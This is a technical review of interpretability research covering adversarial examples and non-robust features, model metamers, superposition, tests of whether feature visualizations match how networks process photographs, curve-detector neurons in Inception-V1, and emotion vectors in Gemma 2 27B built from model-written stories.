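Some of the random-target result may come from visible features, because an attack towards "cat" can add a trace of visible cat features that a new network could learn from. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on the random-target images using only ten features known to be robust. It reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, so this leakage could explain a substantial part of the 63.3%. When trained on the fixed-target images, it reached 6.8%, which is below chance. The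 fixed-target result is therefore better evidence for non-robust features, even though its accuracy is lower.

Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that attacks can also succeed without such features. The method changes an image so that one network gives the target class while ten others, trained in the same way from different starting weights, still give the true class. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, these attacks fooled the original network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time. Standard attacks fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. A network trained on the non-transferring images with fixed targets got only 2.5% of ordinary photographs right and gave the shifted label for 75.9%.

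Nakkiran repeated the original experiment with standard attacks and also got weaker results than Ilyas and colleagues. Accuracy was 23.7% or 33.2%, depending on how the attack measured the size of a change. Both figures are well above chance, but in the first case the network gave the shifted label more often (40.4% of the time) than the true one, so networks don't always prefer non-robust features to visible ones.

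Nakkiran describes the gradient as having two components. One lies along the image manifold and carries features of the target class, and the other is random and lies off the manifold. Standard attacks follow both. The random component may reflect only how one network happened to train. In an artificial task, Nakkiran trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with a tenth of the labels wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, but changes of 0.01 fooled the trained network on almost every test image. The network had been robust after one pass through the data and became fragile as it memorised the wrong labels.

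Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they never meant to rule out such bugs. They claim that fixing the bugs won't remove adversarial examples, because some of these examples use features that help classify ordinary images.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how common each kind is. They repeated the mislabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 and got accuracies of 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for fixed ones. For each network they attacked, they trained four copies from different starting weights and measured how much an attack changed the copies' average output. They divided this by the typical difference in output between real images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the attack changes the copies' output about as much as a real change of class would, while a score near 0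 suggests a bug in the attacked network alone.

With changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, 64.3% of successful attacks on an ordinary network scored below 0.1. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. When the limit was large enough for attacks to alter features of the data, they nearly always did. Crawford and colleagues assume that features of the data are those that all the copies learn, so a useful pattern that only one copy learned would count as a bug.

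They also applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to the attacked images. Images from standard attacks were still classified as the target class 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for images from Nakkiran's method. The 2017 recipe for feature visualization uses similar shifts and rotations, so it may remove many bugs while leaving non-robust features in place. However, the attacks began from photographs, while the recipe begins from noise.

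A network can learn non-robust features even from a dataset built to exclude them. In Crawford and colleagues' version of the robust-dataset experiment, a network trained on the robust dataset kept only 2.0% accuracy under attacks of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. They report that *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) concluded from such a gap that robust features alone don't make a network robust. But most successful attacks on the new network also changed the answers of its copies, which suggests that it had learned non-robust features again. Crawford and colleagues conclude that features depend on how a network processes its data as well as on the data. A definition of a feature should therefore specify which network it describes.

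### Noise that a network treats as a photograph

Adversarial examples look the same to people but different to a network. Model metamers show the reverse, since they look different to people but produce nearly the same activations in a network. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made them in four steps:

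1. Run a natural image through the network and record its activations at a chosen stage.
2. Start a new image from random noise.
3. Change the new image's pixels by gradient descent to reduce the distance between its activations and the recorded ones.
4. Keep the result only if the activations match far better than those of random pairs of natural images and the network assigns both images to the same class.

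Matching one stage closely also matches every later stage, because each stage computes its activations from the one before. Earlier stages can still differ.

Feather and colleagues made metamers from ten image classifiers, including five trained on especially large datasets, and asked people to sort them into 16 categories. Metamers from early stages were usually easy to recognise and looked much like the original photographs. People recognised fewer metamers from later stages, and their accuracy eventually fell close to the 6% expected from guessing. Many of the late images looked like noise, but the networks still classified them about as accurately as photographs. People's recognition declined in the same way for metamers from speech-recognition networks and from image networks trained without labels.

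If a researcher builds a concept vector v for horses from natural photographs at one of these late stages, a metamer of a horse photograph has nearly the same activation h as the photograph, so h·v is nearly the same too. The vector therefore gives a high horse score to an image in which people see only noise. Building the vector from natural examples doesn't prevent this, because the network discarded the difference between the two images before the layer where the researcher measures h. The vector can still sort photographs just as well, because such images don't occur among them.

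Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Late-stage metamers from an ordinary ResNet50 were generally unrecognisable to 28 other networks. Across 219 stages of the image networks, metamers that people recognised more often were also recognised more often by other networks. Much of what these images show is therefore peculiar to one network, so a metamer is good evidence about the network that produced it but weak evidence about what networks in general learn about horses. By contrast, networks with other architectures can learn the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues studied and use them on ordinary photographs.

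The optimiser may not find a representative sample of the images that match a given activation. People might also have invariances that others don't share, and nobody can yet generate metamers for an individual person to check. Feather and colleagues think such quirks are avoidable in networks, because some changes to design or training reduce them considerably.

### Why adversarially trained networks give clearer pictures

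In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used the same simple optimiser on ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. They maximised the activation of units in the second-to-last layer, without random shifts, smoothing or a generator. The images generated from ordinary networks looked meaningless and often still resembled the starting image. In adversarially trained networks, each unit produced a recognisable feature, which was the same whether the search began from noise or from different photographs. Test photographs that strongly activated a unit also contained its feature.

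A simple model in Ilyas and colleagues' paper helps to explain why. Each feature varies around an average of μ in one class and −μ in the other. The best ordinary classifier weights the features by Σ⁻¹μ, where Σ is their covariance. If the features vary independently, each weight is the feature's average divided by its variance. For a sufficiently small attack size, adversarial training leaves μ alone but replaces Σ with

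Σᵣ = Σ/2 + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + Σ²/4)

Here I is the identity matrix, and 1/λ is 0 when there is no attacker and rises as attacks are allowed to be larger.

Suppose shape has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, while a faint pattern has an average of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. Each average is one standard deviation from zero, so the two features are equally good at separating the classes. Ordinary training gives them weights of 1 and 10. If 1/λ = 0.1, adversarial training raises the two variances to about 1.19 and 0.137, and the weights become 0.84 and 0.73. An optimiser following the ordinary classifier's gradient changes the pattern ten times as much as the shape, while one following the robust classifier's gradient changes the shape slightly more than the pattern.

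The optimiser can't be the only cause of the meaningless pictures, because it produces recognisable ones for an adversarially trained network. But this doesn't show that the ordinary network's units had clear meanings hidden behind noise. Adversarial training produces a different network, which relies less on some useful features and classifies fewer ordinary photographs correctly, so its pictures can't tell us what the ordinary network's units respond to. Ilyas and colleagues argue that using a regulariser to make an ordinary network's pictures clearer hides predictive features that the network uses, so those pictures can't replace the originals either.

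Feather and colleagues' experiments with people support much of this. Late-stage metamers from adversarially trained image networks were more recognisable, while training on random changes of the same size had no such benefit. Adding a smoothness penalty to the search also helped with an ordinary network, but less than adversarial training did. None of these changes made late metamers as recognisable as photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, robustness did not significantly predict how recognisable the metamers were (a correlation of 0.31), so something else about the training seems to matter. Zimmermann and colleagues' results, described earlier, suggest a similar limit, since photographs helped people far more than visualizations did, even for a robust network.

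Gorton and Lewis (2025) offer another explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles. Activating one feature slightly raises the apparent activation of others. Suppose 50 unrelated features each overlap with the direction for "dog" by 0.1. Raising one of them by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the dog score, but raising all 50 by that much adds 0.5. Ordinary images activate few features at once, so this interference usually has little effect.

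If this is right, a dog unit's response to noise would be interference from many other features. The response would be a real property of the network but would tell us little about its concept of a dog. Gorton and Lewis also use superposition to explain the mislabelling experiment, since the interfering features are useful on ordinary images.

Gorton and Lewis's evidence is strongest in toy models with 100 features and 20 hidden units. More superposition made these models easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced it. Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real network, so for ResNet18 they used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild activations from a small number of learned features. The autoencoders worked better on adversarially trained networks, and strong attacks activated 2.8 times as many of the learned features in the last layer as clean images did. Both results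 fit the explanation, but they had no way to change superposition in a real network and see whether its vulnerability changed.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues, again in toy models. Of the 100 features, 30 were strong, representing robust features, and 70 were weak, representing non-robust ones. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 at two of them. The set-up made this outcome likely. The strong features were 30 times as large, so losing a weak feature added only about 1/900 as much squared error as losing a strong one. The experiment shows that the two accounts can both be true, but not that real networks work this way.

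### How the answer depends on the use

A researcher who only wants to predict how a unit responds to photographs can ignore inputs that never occur among them, such as the fur detector's pixel pattern and probably late-stage metamers. But the researcher can't ignore non-robust features, because they vary among real photographs. In the dog and cat example, a definition without the pattern would omit the classifier's main source of evidence. Looking unnatural to people is therefore a poor reason to drop something from a definition.

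The answer also changes when an optimiser will act on the definition. Suppose someone trains an image generator to raise the fur detector's activation. The detector ranks photographs by fur perfectly, and its response to the pixel pattern is irrelevant to that task. But that response would lead an unconstrained generator to produce mostly the pattern, with only a third of the maximum fur. Feather and colleagues expect similar trouble in signal enhancement, where a system could improve a recording according to a network's activations without improving it for a listener.

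Nakkiran points out that the mislabelling experiment also implies a way to sabotage training using features that people can't see. An attacker who imperceptibly changed every CIFAR-10 training image, but left the labels correct, could make the resulting classifier give a chosen wrong class for about 43.7% of test photographs. A definition of "cat" based on what people can see in the training images would miss the feature that the classifier had learned.

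## Whether networks process visualizations as they process photographs

A photograph and a visualization can both strongly activate a unit near the end of a network while activating quite different units in earlier layers. The four positions differ first on how often this happens and whether it matters. A visualization can explain how a network handles photographs only if the earlier activations are similar. Those who count responses to unnatural inputs as part of what the network has learned can accept a difference, but the visualization then describes something other than the network's ordinary behaviour.

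### The similarity test on Inception-V1

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet, processes visualizations as it processes photographs. Unlike their theorems, which concern units that could exist, this test examined a network that people use. They made visualizations of output units with the 2017 recipe, ran them and ordinary photographs through the network, and compared the activations at every layer. They reasoned that photographs of cats share features such as paws, and so should activate some of the same units in the layers before the output. If a visualization of the cat unit explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate those units too.

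They chose output units because each one stands for a known class. To choose comparison photographs for a unit inside the network, a researcher would first have to decide what the unit detects, which is what the visualization is supposed to reveal.

Geirhos and colleagues compared lists of activations using Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each number with its place in the order from lowest to highest. Suppose four units give (0, 1, 2, 9) for a visualization and (0, 2, 3, 4) for a photograph. The rank correlation is 1 because the order is the same, but the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is only 0.81 because the last unit responds much more strongly to the visualization. They wanted to know whether the same units were active, not whether their activations were proportional. Rank correlation also avoids giving a visualization a low score merely because it activates a few units unusually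 strongly. Two other measures, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity, gave the same overall result.

A raw correlation is hard to interpret, because any two photographs have something in common. Geirhos and colleagues therefore put the results on a scale set by photographs:

scaled similarity = (V − D) / (S − D)

S is the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, D is the average between photographs of different classes, and V is the average between a visualization and photographs of its class. The scaled similarity is (V − D)/(S − D). If one layer has S = 0.30, D = 0.20 and V = 0.21, the scaled similarity is 0.01/0.10, or 0.1, so a cat visualization is barely more like a cat photograph than a pizza photograph is. If a later layer has S = 0.50, D = 0.10 and V = 0.38, the scaled similarity is 0.28/0.40, or 0.7.

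Inception-V1 has 138 layers and sub-layers, and the researchers estimated that a full comparison of photographs would have taken about 1,800 years. They instead used ten randomly chosen classes, ten visualizations per class and a sample of the possible pairs, and left out photographs that the network misclassified.

The scaled similarity was close to 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Some rise is expected, since the optimiser made these images to activate an output unit and the last few layers feed directly into it. Geirhos and colleagues add that similar activations in late layers can arise in different ways. They conclude that feature visualizations don't explain how networks process natural images.

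### Other reasons for a low score

Early layers respond to edges, colours and simple textures, so a visualization with strange colours and no sky will score low there even if it shows an accurate cat. Geirhos and colleagues accept that visualizations may differ from photographs in such low-level features, but they object that the scores stay low in layers that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe as responding to complex things such as parts of objects.

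Missing backgrounds can lower the score in those layers too. Photographs of boats resemble one another partly because most of them contain water. If water accounts for half of the gap between S and D at some layer, a visualization with a perfect boat and no water would score 0.5. Leaving out the water is an advantage for anyone who wants to separate causes from things that merely occur with them. But missing backgrounds could bring the score down to 0 only if nearly all the similarity between photographs of a class came from their backgrounds, which seems unlikely for ten random classes across some ninety layers and sub-layers.

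The choice of zero point is a more serious problem. D is measured between photographs, which have features in common whatever their subject. A visualization lacks many of these features, so its correlation with photographs starts lower. Suppose again that S = 0.30 and D = 0.20. If a cat visualization has a correlation of 0.20 with cat photographs, its scaled similarity is 0. If a pizza visualization has a correlation of 0.12 with the same photographs, the cat visualization has gained 0.08 from being about cats, close to the 0.10 that a photograph gains. The study's three comparisons don't include visualizations of the wrong class, so they can't rule this out. The network would still be processing the cat visualization differently from a photograph, but a scaled similarity of 0 wouldn't mean that its response at that layer was unrelated to cats.

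Layout may also affect the correlation. The largest layer has 802,816 values (64 channels at each of 112 × 112 positions), so an ear in the corner and an ear in the centre affect different values. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, while visualizations often repeat eyes or fur all over the image. Averaging each channel over its positions before computing the correlation would show how much layout matters.

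A reviewer asked whether visualizations fail only because they are out of distribution. In response, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed S and D with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard networks are roughly 10–15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects from outside ImageNet's classes. In both collections, networks still processed two photographs of the same class much more similarly than they processed visualizations and ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. So using an unfamiliar collection of photographs doesn't by itself remove the similarity. However, both photographs in each pair came from the new collection and shared whatever was unusual about it, whereas the original test compares an unusual image with an ordinary one. Comparing sketches of cats with photographs of cats would be a closer control.

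The study also covers only one network, one visualization method and output units, for which activations can diverge in any of the earlier layers. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that other networks might give different results. They suggest that the difference in processing may explain why people learn less from visualizations than from photographs. However, Borowski and colleagues found that disadvantage for channels inside the network, which the similarity test didn't cover.

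Despite these reservations, the result is good evidence against assuming that an ordinary visualization of an output unit shows how the network processes a photograph. It is weaker evidence for the broader claim that such visualizations explain nothing about how the network processes natural images.

### Images that pass the test

Geirhos and colleagues call their test "a necessary, but not a sufficient, condition" for trusting a method. In their example, a unit responds to grass, and every cow in the dataset stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the test, although the cow is irrelevant to the unit. The photographs that most activate a unit also pass automatically, because they are photographs. The boat example suggests that a perfect score isn't necessary either, since an image can score lower because it correctly leaves something out.

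It is possible to build high similarity into a method. Görgün and colleagues' distribution matching does this by copying the activation patterns of reference photographs. Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Accentuation*, do it by starting the search from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and maximising

f(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

Here f is the activation of the target unit or direction, and h is the list of activations at an earlier layer. The second term penalises differences between the new image's activations at that layer and the photograph's. The method applies the same random crops to both images at each step. The new image exaggerates something already in the photograph. In a photograph of a barber's shop that the network had classified as a truck, the method made the folds of a curtain look more like the side of a truck.

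When Hamblin and colleagues repeated the similarity test with Pearson correlation, ordinary visualizations again did badly. Their own images resembled natural images of the class more than the natural images resembled one another. This is probably because each photograph has its own peculiarities, while exaggerating what is typical of the class can bring an image closer to all the photographs, much as an average face resembles most faces. With λ = 0, their images drifted towards ordinary visualizations. With a very large λ, they scored well in early layers but worse in later ones.

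This shows that optimisation doesn't have to produce unnatural activations, but the starting photograph and the penalty guarantee much of the similarity. A better measure of the method's value is whether people can use the images. Participants saw an explanation of why a photograph activated a feature, then chose which of two similar photographs also activated it strongly. They were right 58.4% of the time with the new images, 55.9% with the photographs that most activate the feature, and 50.3% with no explanation. Hamblin and colleagues report a significant advantage for their images (p = 0.021), but the standard errors are about 5 percentage points, twice the gap between the two kinds of explanation. The photographs being explained were also chosen to be unlike the top-activating ones, which favours a method that starts from the photograph being explained. Hamblin and colleagues caution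 that a realistic image isn't automatically a good explanation.

Similarity to photographs is therefore only half of what an explanation needs. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, state both halves together. They look for a set of images whose average activation reaches a chosen level and whose mix is otherwise as close as possible to that of natural images. If p(x) is the probability of a natural image x and s(x) is its activation, the solution is

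q(x) = p(x)·exp(βs(x)) / Z

where β sets how strongly to favour high activations and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 90% of photographs have no stripes and an activation of 0, 9% have some stripes and an activation of 1, and 1% are very stripy and have an activation of 2. With β = 2, the shares become about 43%, 31% and 26%. An image that never occurs naturally has p(x) = 0 and keeps a share of 0 however strongly it activates the unit, so the fur detector's pixel pattern could never appear.

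Setting β = 0 gives ordinary photographs, which would pass the similarity test but show nothing about the unit. Zhou and colleagues argue that their approach is also more stable than searching a finite dataset, where the search may find only weak examples and a small change in the cut-off can replace many of them. However, their formula requires p, which in practice they have to approximate with an image generator, so it is again unclear what the generator contributes.

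### The curve detectors

The strongest evidence for visualizations comes from the same network, Inception-V1. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in an early layer, 3b, that seem to respond to curves at different angles. They checked the visualizations against photographs, drawings and the network's weights.

The visualizations always showed curves, even with a diversity term. Cammarata and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the neurons don't respond about equally to several unrelated things. But they recognise that a neuron could still behave quite differently at ordinary activations, or respond weakly to a second kind of image.

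For photographs, "Curve Detectors" sampled image patches across the full activation range of one neuron, 3b:379, which is active in 11% of cases. The range included negative values, which the network sets to zero before passing them on. The highest activations came from curves like the one in the visualization. Weak positive activations came from curves that were too flat or at slightly the wrong angle, values near zero mostly from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative values from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred angle. Theorems by Geirhos and colleagues show that a visualization can't guarantee this gradual decline, but the photographs confirmed it for this neuron.

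Cammarata then labelled more than 800 of these images by hand without seeing the activations. Images with different labels had clearly different activations, but strong activations were much rarer than weak ones. The researchers therefore weighted each activation by its size. An activation of 500 that occurs once in 1,000 patches adds 0.5 to the average, as much as an activation of 10 that occurs 50 times. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's average activation.

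That leaves 45% for images labelled as something else, which Cammarata and colleagues attribute to labelling mistakes and to noisy images that activated the neuron by accident. Some mistakes are likely, because after hundreds of images Cammarata had trouble telling faint curves from afterimages. To look for missed curves, the team calculated how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to 3b:379 by multiplying that neuron's activation by the connecting weight. This calculation is exact before the network sets negative values to zero. A visualization of these contributions showed subtle curves in many of the disputed images. This is weaker support than a second person's labels would have been, because it uses one visualization to defend another.

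Many of the photographs that most activate the neuron show clocks, so a researcher who looked only at those might have called it a clock detector. The same calculation showed that the activation came from the curved edges. The team also rotated photographs that activated one of the neurons. Its activation gradually fell while that of the neuron for the next angle rose, as expected if the ten neurons detect rotated versions of the same shape.

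Photographs don't come labelled with the radius and angle of the curves in them, so Cammarata and colleagues drew their own curves. The best drawings raised the neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its dataset average, and they matched the visualization in angle and curvature. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. Sharp angles produced a weaker response, which grew as the team rounded the corner into an arc. These drawings are also generated stimuli, but a person chose them to test a stated hypothesis, so no optimiser could exploit the neuron's quirks. The best drawings still take the neuron far outside its usual range, since in any distribution at most one patch in 577 can be 24 standard deviations above the average.

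The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in angle or curvature sometimes moved the neuron's activation by several standard deviations, a weakness that the other pictures had not revealed. "Curve detector" is a fair summary of the neuron's behaviour, but a reader wouldn't predict these jumps from it.

A network's weights provide evidence that doesn't depend on choosing inputs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that curve-detecting neurons get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors, with strong positive weights arranged along the shape of the curve. Later units that detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces use the output of these neurons. For *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand, according to their understanding of the algorithm. Its neurons responded to drawn curves approximately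 as the trained network's did, across a range of radii and angles. This is strong evidence about how the trained network detects curves, though a comparison on drawings can't show that the two networks would agree on photographs.

Olah and colleagues conclude that curves cause these neurons to respond and that any other cause must be rare or weak, though many smaller weights remain unexplained.

The curve study doesn't contradict the similarity test, because it compared what activates a unit, while the test compared the activations of whole layers. A curve detector has only a few layers before it, and its visualization needs to show only one simple shape. A cat unit combines many features, so an optimiser has many more ways to activate it without making the network process the image as it would a photograph. Cammarata and colleagues chose curves partly because they are easy to draw, and the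 work still took months instead of the week they had planned. Their study shows that a visualization can be right about a unit's ordinary behaviour, but not how often visualizations are right about units that nobody has studied so closely.

Agreement between several checks also doesn't prove that a single neuron is the best unit to define. Cammarata and colleagues had noticed gaps in the angles their ten neurons covered, and thought that "double curve" neurons, which respond at two angles, helped to fill them. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied a sparse autoencoder to the same layer and repeated the test with drawn curves. Some of the features matched the known neurons, while others responded to curves at the missing angles. One double-curve neuron split mainly into two single-curve features and one remaining double-curve feature, which shrank as Gorton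 made the autoencoder sparser. So the network apparently represents some curves with combinations of neurons, which a neuron-by-neuron study would miss. Gorton describes the work as a very early report based on examples, and how the neuron splits depends on the autoencoder's settings.

### Forming hypotheses and confirming them

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore a network and form hypotheses, but not to confirm them. They also advise running the similarity test on any new visualization method and always looking at dataset examples too. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, who advocate feature visualization, similarly wrote in 2017 that visualization alone "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2025) gave a further reason for caution in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*. Like Geirhos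 and colleagues, they altered networks to show false visualizations while behaving almost normally on photographs.

The curve study used visualizations in much the same way. They suggested that the neurons detect curves, and the other checks tested the idea. One neuron in the next layer, 4a, at first looked like a curve detector that also responded at two other angles. But it responded to photographs of the rims of cups and pans seen from the side, so Cammarata and colleagues think it is better described as a detector of tilted circles.

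The visualizations also contain small lines at right angles to the curve, which nobody had thought to look for. Cammarata and colleagues call this effect combing. It appears in many networks, including ones trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. The lines might reflect real objects, such as wheels with spokes and clocks with marks around the rim, or help the neurons detect fur. They might also be a useless side effect of a convenient way to build a curve detector. The team did not clearly favour any of these explanations.

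## Whether emotion vectors built from model-written stories work on natural text

Cammarata and colleagues could check their curve visualizations against hundreds of photographs, because a person can usually see whether a photograph contains a curve. Emotion in text is harder to check. A passage can be frightening without containing any word for fear, and few documents are labeled with the emotions they express. Some researchers therefore build emotion vectors from stories that a language model is asked to write. Sofroniew and colleagues did this in 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell repeated their work on representations, using Gemma 2 27B, whose weights are public, and also tested the vectors on ordinary documents. The results suggest that the vectors respond to emotional passages, but none of the tests measures how reliably.

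### From stories to vectors

The recipe, as Hollowell gives it, has four steps:

1. Take 171 emotion words and 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. Have Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories for every pair of emotion and topic, or 205,200 in all.
2. Run each story through Gemma and average its activations over all tokens from the 50th onward, by which point the emotion should be clear.
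3. Average the results over each emotion's 1,200 stories, and subtract the grand mean over all 171 emotions.
4. Run 500 emotionally neutral dialogues, also written by Claude, through Gemma. Find the main directions in which their activations vary, taking enough of them to cover half the variance, and remove these directions from every vector.

In symbols, the vector for emotion e is

vₑ = (I − UUᵀ)(μₑ − μ)

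Here μₑ is the emotion's average activation, μ is the grand mean, and the columns of U are the main directions of neutral text. If neutral text varied mainly along (1, 0), for example, removing that direction would turn the vector (3, 4) into (0, 4). Hollowell computed vectors at all 46 layers and used layer 31, about two thirds of the way through, for the main results.

In the story prompt, Claude is told to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and surroundings, without using the emotion word or its direct synonyms. Hollowell read 300 of the stories and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion, though nobody else rated them.

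Every topic appears equally often with every emotion, and Claude wrote all the stories being compared, so the vectors exclude topic and Claude's general style. But anything Claude does more for one emotion than for others, such as giving frightened characters a pounding heart, stays in the vector. The clean-up removes such a habit only if the neutral dialogues happen to vary in the same way.

The resulting vectors are arranged sensibly. The nearest neighbour of "afraid" is "scared", with a cosine similarity of 0.987. The 171 vectors differ most along a direction that correlates at 0.72 with people's ratings of valence for 45 of the words, and second most along one that correlates at 0.67 with their ratings of arousal. Hollowell doesn't count the arousal result as a successful replication, because it appears only in later layers and with the full set of emotions. Since the vectors come entirely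 from the stories, their agreement with people's ratings can't show what the vectors respond to in other text.

### Whether similar vectors respond to the same tokens

Hollowell collected 47,274 documents (25.1 million tokens) from four public sources. Two are general text collections, Common Corpus and the Pile, and two contain conversations between people and chatbots. All of this text existed before the study, although chatbots wrote some of the conversation text.

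Hollowell tested whether vectors that point in similar directions also score highly on the same tokens. For each of the 14,535 pairs of vectors, Hollowell correlated the two sets of scores across tokens, then compared these correlations with the cosines between the vectors. The correlations and cosines agreed closely (r = 0.907). The test used only the 723 documents with the highest scores for one vector or another, because the analysis had stored token-by-token scores only for those. Agreement hardly changed when Hollowell subtracted each document's average score (r = 0.895) or left out the tokens with extreme scores (r = 0.894).

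Hollowell takes this as a sign that the arrangement isn't simply an artefact of the stories. But a good part of the agreement could arise whatever the vectors stand for. If Σ is the covariance of the activations h on natural text, the scores of two vectors a and b have the correlation

corr(h·a, h·b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

When activations vary equally in all directions, the correlation between the scores for vectors a and b equals the cosine between a and b. For example, a = (1, 0) and b = (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8, so their scores correlate at 0.8. If activations vary three times as widely along the second axis as along the first, the correlation falls to 0.41.

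The result therefore shows that natural text doesn't stretch the activation space enough to disrupt the arrangement found in the stories, but not that high scores on natural text go with emotions. A useful control would be to apply the same random rotation to all 171 vectors, which keeps every cosine but destroys the meaning. If the rotated vectors also gave about 0.9, the agreement wouldn't be evidence about emotion. Hollowell's two checks deal with shared topics and extreme tokens instead.

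### Scores on the original stories and on ordinary text

Another test compared each vector's score on its own stories with its distribution of scores on natural text. The gap was at least 1.01 standard deviations of the natural scores for all 171 vectors, with a median of 2.08. The gap was widest for emotions with a distinctive manner, such as "playful" (3.86) and "sleepy" (3.82). It was below 1.2 for "troubled", "upset", "unhappy" and "hurt", probably because, as Hollowell suggests, ordinary text contains a lot of general distress.

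If the natural scores followed a bell curve, about 2% would exceed the stories' score for a vector with a gap of 2.08, and about 16% would for a vector with a gap of 1.01. A high score for "upset" would then be weak evidence that a passage is about being upset.

The stories in this test are the ones that produced the vectors, so some of the gap is guaranteed. Let m be the average activation on natural text, and let v be the emotion's vector scaled to length 1. The gap, before dividing by the standard deviation, is

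(μₑ − m)·v = (μₑ − μ)·v + (μ − m)·v

The first term is always positive because the recipe makes v from μₑ − μ. The second term compares the average story across all emotions with natural text, so it can reflect the difference between Claude's fiction and other writing. A vector that captured only Claude's habits when writing about fear could also have a wide gap. Hollowell therefore describes the result as a calibration of scale, not independent evidence of what the vectors mean.

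The calibration is still useful because a vector can fail it. Hollowell reports that Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a probe to detect a character's lasting emotional state. The probe's scores on natural documents were very low, and the passages it scored highest showed little discernible emotion. They attributed both results to overfitting.

### Where the scores peak

Hollowell also found the highest-scoring token for each vector. For 90 of the 171 vectors (52.6%), it was a numeral, a punctuation mark or other symbol, whitespace, or a function word. Hollowell didn't judge whether the other 81 tokens suited their emotions, and a token such as "pounding" could describe a heart or a hammer, so the true share of misleading top tokens is probably higher.

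Random directions also peak on such tokens. Of 200 random directions, 66.0% did, compared with 51.5% of emotion vectors (a slightly different figure from the one above, taken from this comparison). The emotion vectors therefore peak on meaningful words more often than random directions do. The gap of 14.5 percentage points would be nearly three standard errors if all the peaks were independent, but many aren't. For example, eight of the ten vectors in the joy family peak on the same numeral in the same conversation.

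The largest group is the 36 vectors that peak on numerals. LMSYS-Chat-1M, one of the conversation collections, replaces people's names with placeholders such as NAME_1, and these vectors peak on the digit. Their emotions include "embarrassed", "humiliated" and "outraged", and Hollowell notes that all 36 concern how one person sees or relates to another. Passages about such emotions are likely to contain names.

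The score on the digit may be an accident of the anonymisation. Alternatively, the network may collect the emotional tone of a passage at tokens that carry little meaning themselves, as earlier research found for positive and negative sentiment. Gemma processes text from left to right, so in Hollowell's example, "NAME_1 was overjoyed", the score on the digit can reflect only the text before it, not "overjoyed". Hollowell proposes removing the emotion directions only at such tokens, to see whether the surrounding passage keeps its scores, but hasn't run the experiment.

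The peak seldom falls on the name of the emotion. Hollowell took the 20 highest-scoring documents for each vector, or 3,420 counting repeats. Only 148 contained the emotion word, and the peak fell on that word in 9 of them (6.1%). This is still much better than chance. The 723 distinct documents average about 1,150 tokens, so a peak placed at random would hit a word that appears once in about one document in 1,150. There is also little reason to expect a higher rate, since Claude wrote the stories used to build the vectors without using the emotion words.

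Closely related vectors are hard to tell apart by their peaks. Hollowell listed the top 20 passages for each of 16 fear-related vectors and found only 72 distinct peaks among the 320 entries. "Frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 passages. Hollowell wrote that at these extremes the fear family acts as "a single racing-heart detector". Much of this overlap is unavoidable when vectors point in almost the same direction. The story prompt's instructions to describe physical sensations without naming the fear may also have contributed.

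Hollowell concludes that the vectors reliably find emotional passages but often point to the wrong part of the passage. The evidence about passages is less exact than the evidence about tokens. The paper shows high-scoring extracts for twelve emotions, and the emotional stretches stand out in them, but Hollowell chose these extracts because they were suitable to print. Most of the highest-scoring passages for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotional content. Scores peaked on citations and on contractions such as "don't", and a patent for a combustion engine ranked high for both emotions. Hollowell doesn't report how many passages fit their emotion overall, and people easily find themes in top-scoring text. The BERT study showed that they do so even when the directions are random.

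In a further test on twelve scenarios with known emotions, the correct vector never had the highest raw score, because some vectors score higher than others on almost any text. After Hollowell subtracted each vector's average score, the correct vector ranked in the top 15 for all twelve scenarios, which is a looser standard than ranking first. Hollowell made this change after seeing the first result, so he treats the second only as a clue. Even so, the results suggest that researchers should not label a document with the emotion that has the highest raw score.

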